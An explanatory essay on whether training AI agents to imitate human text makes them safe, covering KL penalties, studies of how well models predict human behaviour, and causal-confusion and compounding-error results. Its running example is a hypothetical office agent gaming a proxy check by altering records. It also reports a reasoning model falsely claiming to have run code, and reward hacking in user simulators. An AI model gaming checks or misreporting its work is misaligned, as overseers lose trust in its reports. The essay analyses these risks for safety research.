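# Imitating human text as the base of an AI agent: what it does and does not guarantee for safety

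## How a text predictor becomes an agent

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given text, the probability of each piece of text that could come next. Developers train the network on trillions of words, most of them written by people, and then train it further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Such a system is an agent when it works through a task in many steps, each depending on the result of the previous one. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that companies now build on them, began as text predictors.

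Because the agent starts as a model that imitates human text, there is some hope that it will be safe. People almost never do catastrophic things, so a machine that faithfully copies people should almost never do them either. This hope fits the first stage of training best, because that stage consists only of copying. Later stages change whom the system copies or replace copying with something else.

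### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really followed and computes a loss, the number that training tries to make small: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token. Suppose a document contains the words "the two columns do not balance", and the model, given everything up to "not", puts 50% on "match" and 10% on "balance". Its loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With 50% on "balance" the loss would have been 0.69. An optimiser nudges the model's parameters so as to lower the loss, and does so again for the rest of the corpus. For a text of $T$ tokens the total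 is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of the whole text is the product of these factors, so a low loss means that the model assigns the whole text a high probability. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as behaviour cloning, the usual term for learning to act by copying recorded behaviour, which in this case is writing.

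The result is a base model. Predicting text well requires more than matching its style. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can only continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" correctly if it has learned how to multiply. But a base model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

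The Allen Institute for AI published the whole training recipe for its Olmo 3 models, which few developers do, so they are a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more so that the model could handle longer texts. Training on prediction took about 47 of the 56 days that the larger model needed. The midtraining material deliberately includes instructions and step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for later training, so even this base model does not simply reflect what people happened to write.

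### Prompts, examples and rewards

The simplest way to get an assistant from a base model is to prompt it, which changes no parameters. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, and may put complete conversations before it as examples (Marks and colleagues describe an early version with fourteen). The model then fills in the assistant's next reply. It is still predicting text, but the input makes the most likely continuation a helpful reply in the voice of a character, or persona, that suits the dialogue.

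Post-training, all the training after the base model, makes such behaviour the default. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this stage by the same next-token loss as pre-training, so it is also imitation, but of a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. At this stage, though, the model partly imitates other language models, which themselves learned by imitating people. According to Lambert, the roughly one million examples for Tülu 3 came mainly from other language models, including GPT-4o. Ettinger and colleagues also used synthetic examples with long passages of reasoning.

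In reward-based training, the model generates its own responses instead of copying reference text. Something scores these responses, and the optimiser makes high-scoring ones more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that network with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the general chat version of Olmo 3 is trained first on supervised examples of reasoning, then on supervised examples of instructions, then with preference optimisation, and finally with verifiable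 rewards.

Lambert traces the modern form of this recipe to experiments in 2017 in which people compared clips of an agent playing Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text and added a penalty to keep the rewarded model close to the original, partly because the reward model is only valid for text like that it was trained on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned the method into a product at OpenAI, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Forty contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, and the team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised training, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. They justified the effort by arguing that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. The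 contractors preferred the output of the team's model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, and rewards from automatic checkers spread after that.

### Where text becomes action

In ordinary RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one response. An agent instead runs in a loop, which *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalises as beginning when the model receives a goal and a first observation. The model generates some reasoning and then an action, and a surrounding program executes the action and returns the next observation. This repeats until the episode ends, when the model receives a reward if the task succeeded.

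An agent's actions are also text. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's output into free text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and actions, which are usually delimited by special markers and can fetch information or change the state of an outside system. The same network produces both, token by token. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the environment executes a command only after the model has completed it with an end marker. Once executed, the command can delete a file or send a payment.

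The rest of this discussion uses the example of an office agent that must close a company's accounts at the end of the month, when the accounts do not balance. The agent can report the gap, ask a colleague about it, or alter a record so that the totals agree. Each option is a short string of tokens, and the program around the model will execute whichever one the model outputs.

Now suppose that the developers train the agent with a reward for closing accounts, and that an automatic check awards it whenever the totals agree. This is a proxy reward: it matches what the designers want only imperfectly. Altering a record earns as much as finding the missing invoice, and takes less time. (Altering a record is hardly a catastrophe, and real clerks do it now and then. It stands in for acts that people could commit and nearly always don't.)

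### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything seen so far. The agent in the loop is a policy. In the state just described, it might assign 70% to reporting, 29% to asking and 1% to altering. A clerk's behaviour is also a policy if we imagine the same clerk, or many clerks, facing that situation repeatedly.

The demonstrator is the person or people whose recorded behaviour a model learns to imitate, and an imitation learner is a system trained only to do what the demonstrator would do in the same situation. The terms "trusted policy" and "base policy" come from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). The trusted policy is the demonstrator's real behaviour, which is trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. If the concern is the safety of records,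 a slow and rude clerk who keeps them safe still counts. The base policy is the imitating model that developers compare the agent with while training it with rewards. It is often not the raw base model. Lambert notes that most developers use the model they have after supervised fine-tuning, and some use an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning.

The usual measure of how far one policy departs from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

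$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two are identical and grows without limit as they become more different. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence for $P$ that an observer can expect to collect when $P$ is choosing the actions and the observer is unsure whether it might be $Q$. The expected evidence from each step adds up over an episode, so a KL budget, which is a ceiling on the total, covers the whole episode.

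The order of the two matters, because $P$ supplies the weights. Reduce the accounts to two outcomes, altering a record and not altering one. Let the clerk alter a record once in 10,000 cases, and let the model put the chance at 1 in 100, a hundredfold overestimate. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model}) = 0.0001 \ln \tfrac{0.0001}{0.01} + 0.9999 \ln \tfrac{0.9999}{0.99} \approx 0.0095 \text{ nats},$$

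while KL(model || human) comes to about 0.036 nats, nearly four times as much. With the human first, the act that the model overrates hardly counts, since the human hardly ever does it. The opposite mistake is dearer. If the clerk altered records once in 100 cases and the model said once in 10,000, KL(human || model) would be the 0.036.

Prediction training shrinks the version with the human first. The average loss of a model on human text splits into two parts:

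$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[-\log \text{model}(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[-\log \text{human}(x)] + \mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model}).$$

The first part is the unpredictability of people themselves, which training cannot reduce, so any reduction in the loss comes from reducing the second part. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the same identification in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, but add that the "human" in the formula is in practice the finite set of texts in the training data.

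The penalty that developers add during reinforcement learning has a different pair in it. The agent's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\text{reward}] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{model}),$$

where the model is the base policy and β sets the price of leaving it; the optimum is the base policy with its probabilities reweighted towards high reward. Now the agent supplies the weights, and the penalty is heavy wherever the agent often does something that the model rates as unlikely. An agent that altered the record in half of all cases, against the model's 1 in 100, would run up 1.61 nats on that single decision. So training pulls the model towards the human in one direction of the divergence and holds the agent near the model in the other. Neither term compares the agent with the human. Cohen and colleagues put weight on exactly this point: a small KL(trusted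 || base) is all that one can count on from imitation.

### The safety hope

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an AI trained purely to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well. They do think that other kinds of AI are worth worrying about.

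Even if this hope is fulfilled, imitation would make bad behavior rare but would not eliminate it. A perfect copy of the clerk above would still alter about a hundred records in a million closings. Imitation may also limit what a system can do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that imitation has much the same safety benefits as its own proposal, having a model predict what humans would produce, but sees no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. Developers want systems that do exceed those abilities, and training with rewards is the obvious way to build them.

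The hope that imitation will make the office agent safe depends on four conditions, each of which can fail separately. First, the copy must be accurate, especially about rare acts, where the example shows that a hundredfold error barely changes the loss. Second, the accuracy must carry over to action, even though most of the training data records what people wrote about accounts, not what they did to them. Third, the agent must copy the honest bookkeeper rather than the embezzler, the novelist who invented an embezzler, or another language model. Fourth, the resemblance must last through optimisation, in which the agent closes thousands of practice accounts and receives a reward each time the totals agree.

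## How accurately text models predict human behaviour

Researchers can test how well a model copies people by giving it the record of a real experiment up to the point where a participant responds, then checking the probability it assigns to the participant's actual response. Psychologists have done this on a large scale, partly because they want to use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Their results also show how closely the text model underlying an agent matches human behaviour.

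### Base models and their post-trained versions

The largest such test uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled it from data contributed by researchers around the world (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026). Each transcript covers one person's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, every stimulus and every response. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the string is an English word and another if it is not. Other experiments involve gambles, slot machines with unknown odds, games about sharing money, and moral dilemmas.

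The score is the same loss used in pre-training, averaged over only the participant's responses. The best model was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% on the real response (the geometric mean). No model could get a loss near zero, because people are inconsistent and some tasks, such as free word association, allow many responses.

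Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The base model predicted human behaviour better in almost every pairing. They measured the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The gap averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

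Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these effects are very small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the base model was lower than one from its post-trained version about 53% of the time. But the gap has grown across successive generations of one developer's models. For instruction-tuned models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

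Post-trained models may predict human behaviour less well than base models partly because they are more certain, but certainty does not explain the whole difference. Greater certainty can raise a model's loss without changing its top guess. Suppose that clerks whose accounts do not balance report the discrepancy in 70% of cases, ask a colleague in 29% and alter a record in 1%. A model with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.65 nats. A model that puts 97% on reporting, 2.9% on asking and 0.1% on altering has a loss of 1.12, but its top guess is the same and is still right 70% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore also compared how often each model's top guess was right, using experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models were right less often than the base models, which greater certainty alone would not cause, so post-training must also have changed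 which response they rank first.

The base models' advantage depends on the kind of decision. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting many rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the human decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and base models still won five to one when both models received the same plain text. Post-trained models won by about four to one in single-round games and about two to one in choices between two lotteries. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training shifts predictions towards what people ought to do, which describes people fairly well in a simple one-off choice but badly once they have a history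 of favours and grudges with an opponent.

The two studies seem to disagree about lotteries, since Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choices. The difference in scoring may explain this, because logarithmic loss heavily penalises a model for being overconfident and correlation does not.

A model that resembles people less is not necessarily more dangerous, because it might differ by being fairer or more patient. But its safety then has to come from something other than its likeness to people.

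### Matching a population

A model can accurately predict the proportions in a group without being able to predict what any one member will do. If 30% of voters favour a measure, a model that gives every voter a 30% chance of favouring it gets the overall share right, but its predictions don't distinguish the voters who favour the measure from those who don't.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well models match populations. They turned 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests into multiple-choice questions, and obtained from 45 models a prediction of how a given population would divide among the options. Their score is

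$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the real distribution of human responses, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ spreads the probability evenly over the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. (In practice the bottom of the fraction is an average over the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero.) A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even spread scores 0.

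The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The models date from 2025 and earlier. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better, but giving a model more time to reason did not help. The best models predicted stated opinions well but were less accurate on choices, such as which gamble to take or whom a self-driving car should spare.

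On SimBench, large instruction-tuned models scored well above the best base model, which reached only 15.90. This seems to contradict Psych-201, but the amount of disagreement among people partly explains the difference. Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gives the same response. The gain shrank steadily as human responses became more varied, and instruction tuning lowered the score on the most divided questions.

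For instruction-tuned models, SimBench measures knowledge about people, which is not the same as behaving like them. Hu and colleagues read base models' predictions from their token probabilities, but they asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages in words, because the stated percentages were much more accurate than those models' token probabilities. An agent acts by sampling from its token probabilities, so it could correctly state that 1% of clerks alter records and still alter them at a quite different rate itself.

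### Predicting a person

Information about a particular person does little to improve predictions of their behaviour. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on prediction ranged from a d of −0.02, a slight harm, to 0.02. The interviews helped no more in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that each transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, which may predict the next one better than any of these facts.

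Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested prediction without such a record of the current session. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then asked both the twins and the people new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. To calculate accuracy, they divided the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the average from one. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than other people have twins that answer higher than other twins.

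| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The questions only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 achieved by a model with no information about the person, and random answers get 0.629. The full set of answers does improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. The twins did not match the population especially well either. Their average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about as accurate as asking ten real people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where models often achieved a low average error by staying close to how people in general respond, though GPT-4 was a partial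 exception.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer a reason why a few facts do not pin down a person. They describe human dialogue, and a base model trained on it, as a mixture of speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz,$$

where $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the text so far and $z$ stands for everything about the speaker that the text does not state, such as beliefs, mood and aims. A few traits in $c$ still leave $z$ wide open. If the prompt describes a 45-year-old accountant with two children, both honest and dishonest accountants fit it. Long life stories narrow the mixture more, as do samples of the person's own conversation.

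If the office agent's model matches the population of clerks and starts each month's accounts afresh, the company in effect gets a new clerk every month, instead of one person whose references it can check.

### Training models on behaviour

Training on records of human behaviour improves prediction considerably. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller forerunner of Psych-201. Psych-101 holds 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They computed the loss only on the human responses and trained a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. On participants held out of training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats, against 0.58 for Llama. The typical probability given to a person's real choice rose from about 56%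 to 64%, which corresponded to an effect size (d) of 0.20. Centaur also beat the specialised psychological model in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available.

Some of the gain carried over to tasks outside the training data. When a familiar experiment used magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur's loss was 0.51 against Llama's 0.63. With three slot machines, where the closest training experiments had two, it was 0.42 against 0.62. On logical reasoning, which the team deliberately left out of the training data, it was 1.65 against 1.92. In the later Psych-201 study, Centaur's average gain on new tasks was a d of 0.28, about twice the size of the drop caused by post-training for instructions or reasoning. So further training does not have to make a model less human-like. Centaur did less well on SimBench's surveys and other questions, scoring 8.54, which was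 better than the base Llama model but well below the instruction-tuned one's 16.56.

In these tests, Centaur sees the participant's real earlier choices before predicting each new one, whereas an agent has to continue from its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. If a player changes machines once in 100 rounds, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right. When the same rule plays by itself, it stays with the first machine it picks, even after the odds swap.

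Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices in this task better than the instruction-tuned Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The comparison data for this task came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people. Namazova and colleagues used human data for two other tasks, where Centaur's own play also differed from the human pattern.

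One of those, the horizon task, varies how many choices remain, to test whether people explore more when they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this task by itself, and it earned an average reward of 54.12, close to the 52.78 that people earned. Different patterns of choices can earn similar rewards, so that result is compatible with the criticism. The unresolved disagreement is about exploration. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored at a human level, while Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of the horizon.

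Other teams train models to talk like people, often so that developers can test assistants on simulated users. For *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gathered 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, including chat logs, forum threads and psychological experiments. Further training a base model with 8 billion parameters to predict this material raised its score on their set of 23 tasks from 26.9 to 41.1. After they added reinforcement learning on each task, the final model came first or joint first on 8 of the 23, more than any frontier model they compared. In a separate test with software agents, it scored 93.2 on how users react, against 93.5 for real users.

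In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for passing as a particular user. A second language model saw the user's history and two replies, one real and one generated, and judged which was more likely to be the user's. When people later made the same kind of judgment, they mistook the generated reply for the real one 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% of the time on Reddit. Random guessing would give 50% in both cases.

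A reply can pass this test without being what the person would have said, because one person could say many things in the same situation and the reward allows for all of them. On another set of dialogues, the model's replies scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to the user's real replies.

Both projects also ran into reward hacking, where a model raises its score in ways its designers did not want. Wang and colleagues capped the reward so that their model would gain nothing by seeming more human than real people, and Zhou and colleagues built detectors for the tricks they found. A simulator trained this way is no longer a pure imitator, and its reward is still a proxy even though the goal is to be like a person.

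Kang and colleagues avoid such rewards. In their "tandem", a base model writes several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one without editing it, which gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow equations for how people revise their beliefs. This reduced the error by 26.5% on settings of the equations not used in training. However, the models were trained to match a theory of human judgment rather than records of people's actual judgments.

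### Rare and serious acts

These studies provide little evidence about the conduct on which safety depends. Most of the experiments in Psych-201 involve low-stakes choices written out as text, and its dilemmas about vehicles that must hit someone are hypothetical. The experiments offer no opportunity to embezzle money or disable a safety system. Tests of agents that take real actions over many steps are separate from these studies.

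SimBench includes a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others. Even the best models predicted people's answers very badly, often worse than if they had assumed that people choose each option equally often. Answering a questionnaire is not the same as manipulating someone, but accuracy on ordinary questions evidently does not guarantee accuracy on questions about less respectable attitudes.

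Even if an experiment did offer the chance to do something terrible, a model's error in predicting how often people would do it would barely affect its average score. In the earlier example, overestimating a clerk's rate of altering records a hundredfold added only about 0.0095 nats to the model's loss. The best model's average loss on Psych-201 is more than 160 times that. SimBench has the same weakness. The clerks in the earlier example report in 70% of cases, ask in 29% and alter records in 1%. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% scores 73, and so does a prediction of 60%, 39% and 1%, although the first puts altering at ten times its real rate.

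The samples are also too small to measure rare behaviour. Binz and colleagues kept at most 100 participants from each dataset for testing. If one participant in 10,000 would commit some act when given a single opportunity, the act has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

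## Why predicting text is not the same as acting

A transcript in Psych-201 gives a model nearly all the information the participant had. Ordinary writing about work is much less complete, because people describe a small part of what they do, often afterwards, for readers who already know the setting. An agent trained on that writing has to act in the setting itself, where each choice changes what it sees next.

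### What people leave out of writing

A bookkeeper closing the month's accounts opens the ledger, compares two columns, scrolls back, finds a paper invoice in a tray and asks someone across the room about a date. The only written trace may be an email saying that the accounts are closed. Nobody writes down the other steps, because anyone who does the job already knows them.

The events that people describe are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose clerks alter a record in 100 out of a million monthly closings. If half of those cases end up in print, because fraud makes news, but only one in 10,000 of the ordinary closings does, there will be 50 stories about an alteration and about 100 about an uneventful month. A perfect predictor of those texts would give an alteration a probability of one third, when the real rate is 1 in 10,000. The bias can also go the other way, since a clerk who gets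 away with it has good reason to keep quiet. A model may assign different probabilities when its input is a live ledger than when it is the opening of a news story. But pre-training only corrects its predictions about documents, and few documents look like an accounting program in use.

Documents mix true reports with fiction, boasting and lies. People write "I checked the figures twice" when they have checked, when they haven't, and when they are writing dialogue for a novel. A model learns where such a sentence tends to appear, which is only loosely related to whether it is true.

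In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it claimed to have done so on its own laptop, a 2021 MacBook Pro, and to have copied the numbers into its answer. Such claims are usually true in the human text that a model learns to imitate. Imitation is probably only part of the explanation, because Transluce found such inventions more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, which suggests that later training made the problem worse. The equivalent for the office agent would be to write in the file that it had confirmed the balance with the bank when it had not.

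### Acting without what the writer knew

Even a complete and truthful record of someone's actions can mislead an imitator if it omits what the person knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and opens the right box every time. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

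Let $\Theta$ be the box with the prize, $A$ the box that the expert opens and $O$ what is inside. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so the model gives each choice of $A$ a probability of one half. Once it sees the choice, it predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct, and no model could make better ones from these records.

Now let the model choose a box by sampling from its own prediction. It picks box 1, say, and finds the frog half the time. But when the model treats its pick as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

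$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The model predicts with certainty that whichever box it picks will contain the prize. Inferring the prize's location from the choice of box was valid for the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The model's choice did not depend on this, so it is no evidence of where the prize is.

The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, which the theory of causal inference writes as $do(A)$. An intervention sets the value of $A$ from outside and so cuts its link with $\Theta$. The factor for the probability of the action drops out of Bayes' rule, leaving

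$$P(\Theta=1 \mid do(A=1)) = P(\Theta=1) = \tfrac12,$$

and the predicted chance of a prize falls to one half, as it should. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, just not from having opened it.

In a longer task, the mistake also affects later choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator doesn't know which machine is best, plays machine 3, and wins nothing. That loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third (0.25/0.75). But an imitator that treats its own play as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double after a loss. In two of three sample runs of twenty rounds, such an imitator settled on a wrong machine.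 In all three runs where the imitator treated its plays as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best one.

A language model can treat its own guesses as evidence, because the tokens it generates go back into its input alongside text from other sources. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input contains the claim that Maxwell wrote the paper. Claims in that form usually come from people who know who the author is, so the model continues as if the claim were established.

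The office agent could falsify a record in the same way. A clerk who enters a bank fee to explain a small gap has seen the fee on the bank's statement. The agent might enter a fee because one often comes next in such records, and then treat its own entry as evidence that the statement shows one. The entry is false even though the clerk was honest and the agent's probabilities may match the clerk's exactly given what the records show, because the trusted policy is safe only when whoever follows it knows what the clerk knew.

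How much this matters depends on what the agent can observe. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal the hidden facts, as they would if the agent opened the bank statement before making an entry. When the facts stay hidden, they propose having the expert supervise the agent's own attempts. The agent acts, and at each step the expert, who knows where the prize is, shows what they would have done. The training loss depends on the probability the agent gave to the expert's choice, but the episode continues from the action the agent took.

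Recorded demonstrations can't generally replace that expert. If the agent picks box 2 where the expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably somewhere else when the expert made it. More recordings of the same kind would not solve this, even if they covered every possible sequence of actions, because the learner also needs some assumption about what the expert might have known.

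Douglas and colleagues found that training a model on its own attempts can remove the false confidence. They used a padlock with 15 switches, ten with a fixed correct setting and five whose correct setting changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the model learned to predict that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches. The KL divergence between the model's predicted and actual success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. But the model still didn't have the code, and its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

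A model can also mispredict its own future moves. In another of their examples, a player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart. So a model trained on their games and asked to play like a winner starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It would win every game it started with a diamond, because winners who start that way always play two more, but its first move reflects the odds for players who choose the later cards at random.

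Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own winning games removes this caution and, in the limit, produces a policy that is optimal for winning. This retraining moves the model further from the people it learned from, and it requires some way to decide which games count as wins. If the office agent's automatic check made that decision, the retraining data would include the closings in which the agent altered a record to make the totals agree.

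### How errors grow over an episode

An imitator that sees everything the demonstrator saw can still make occasional mistakes, and a mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstrator ever got into. It has no examples to follow there, so another mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If an imitator picks the wrong action with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and each of $T$ steps costs at most 1, then

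$$\text{cost of imitator} \le \text{cost of demonstrator} + T^2 \epsilon.$$

The square arises because the agent has up to $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 100 steps and one wrong action in a thousand, the extra cost can be as high as 10, out of a possible 100. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, it would be about 0.1. On some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the length, so no bound that grows more slowly holds for every task.

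Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on a recording of the demonstrator performing the task. Then the learner performs the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The learner retrains on the recording and all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error in situations that the learners themselves reach. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

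If the demonstrator can quickly correct a mistake, as a clerk can with a wrong entry, $u$ is a small constant and the extra error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If not, as with a payment that has already left the country, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger therefore provides little assurance for acts that can't be undone. It also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training (asking for help while at work is a separate approach, with its own guarantees).

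Language models train on fixed text without a demonstrator to correct them, so the quadratic bound might seem to rule them out for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it doesn't necessarily. They analyse imitation with the logarithmic loss, the one used in pre-training. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most

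$$\frac{8R \, \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $R$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner could end up with. The length of the episode does not appear.

The proof works with whole episodes instead of single steps. An imitator loses at most $R$ in an episode where it departs from the demonstrator, and nothing otherwise. The logarithmic loss limits the probability of such a departure. This probability is the same whether it is measured along the demonstrator's path or the imitator's, so unfamiliar situations add no further penalty.

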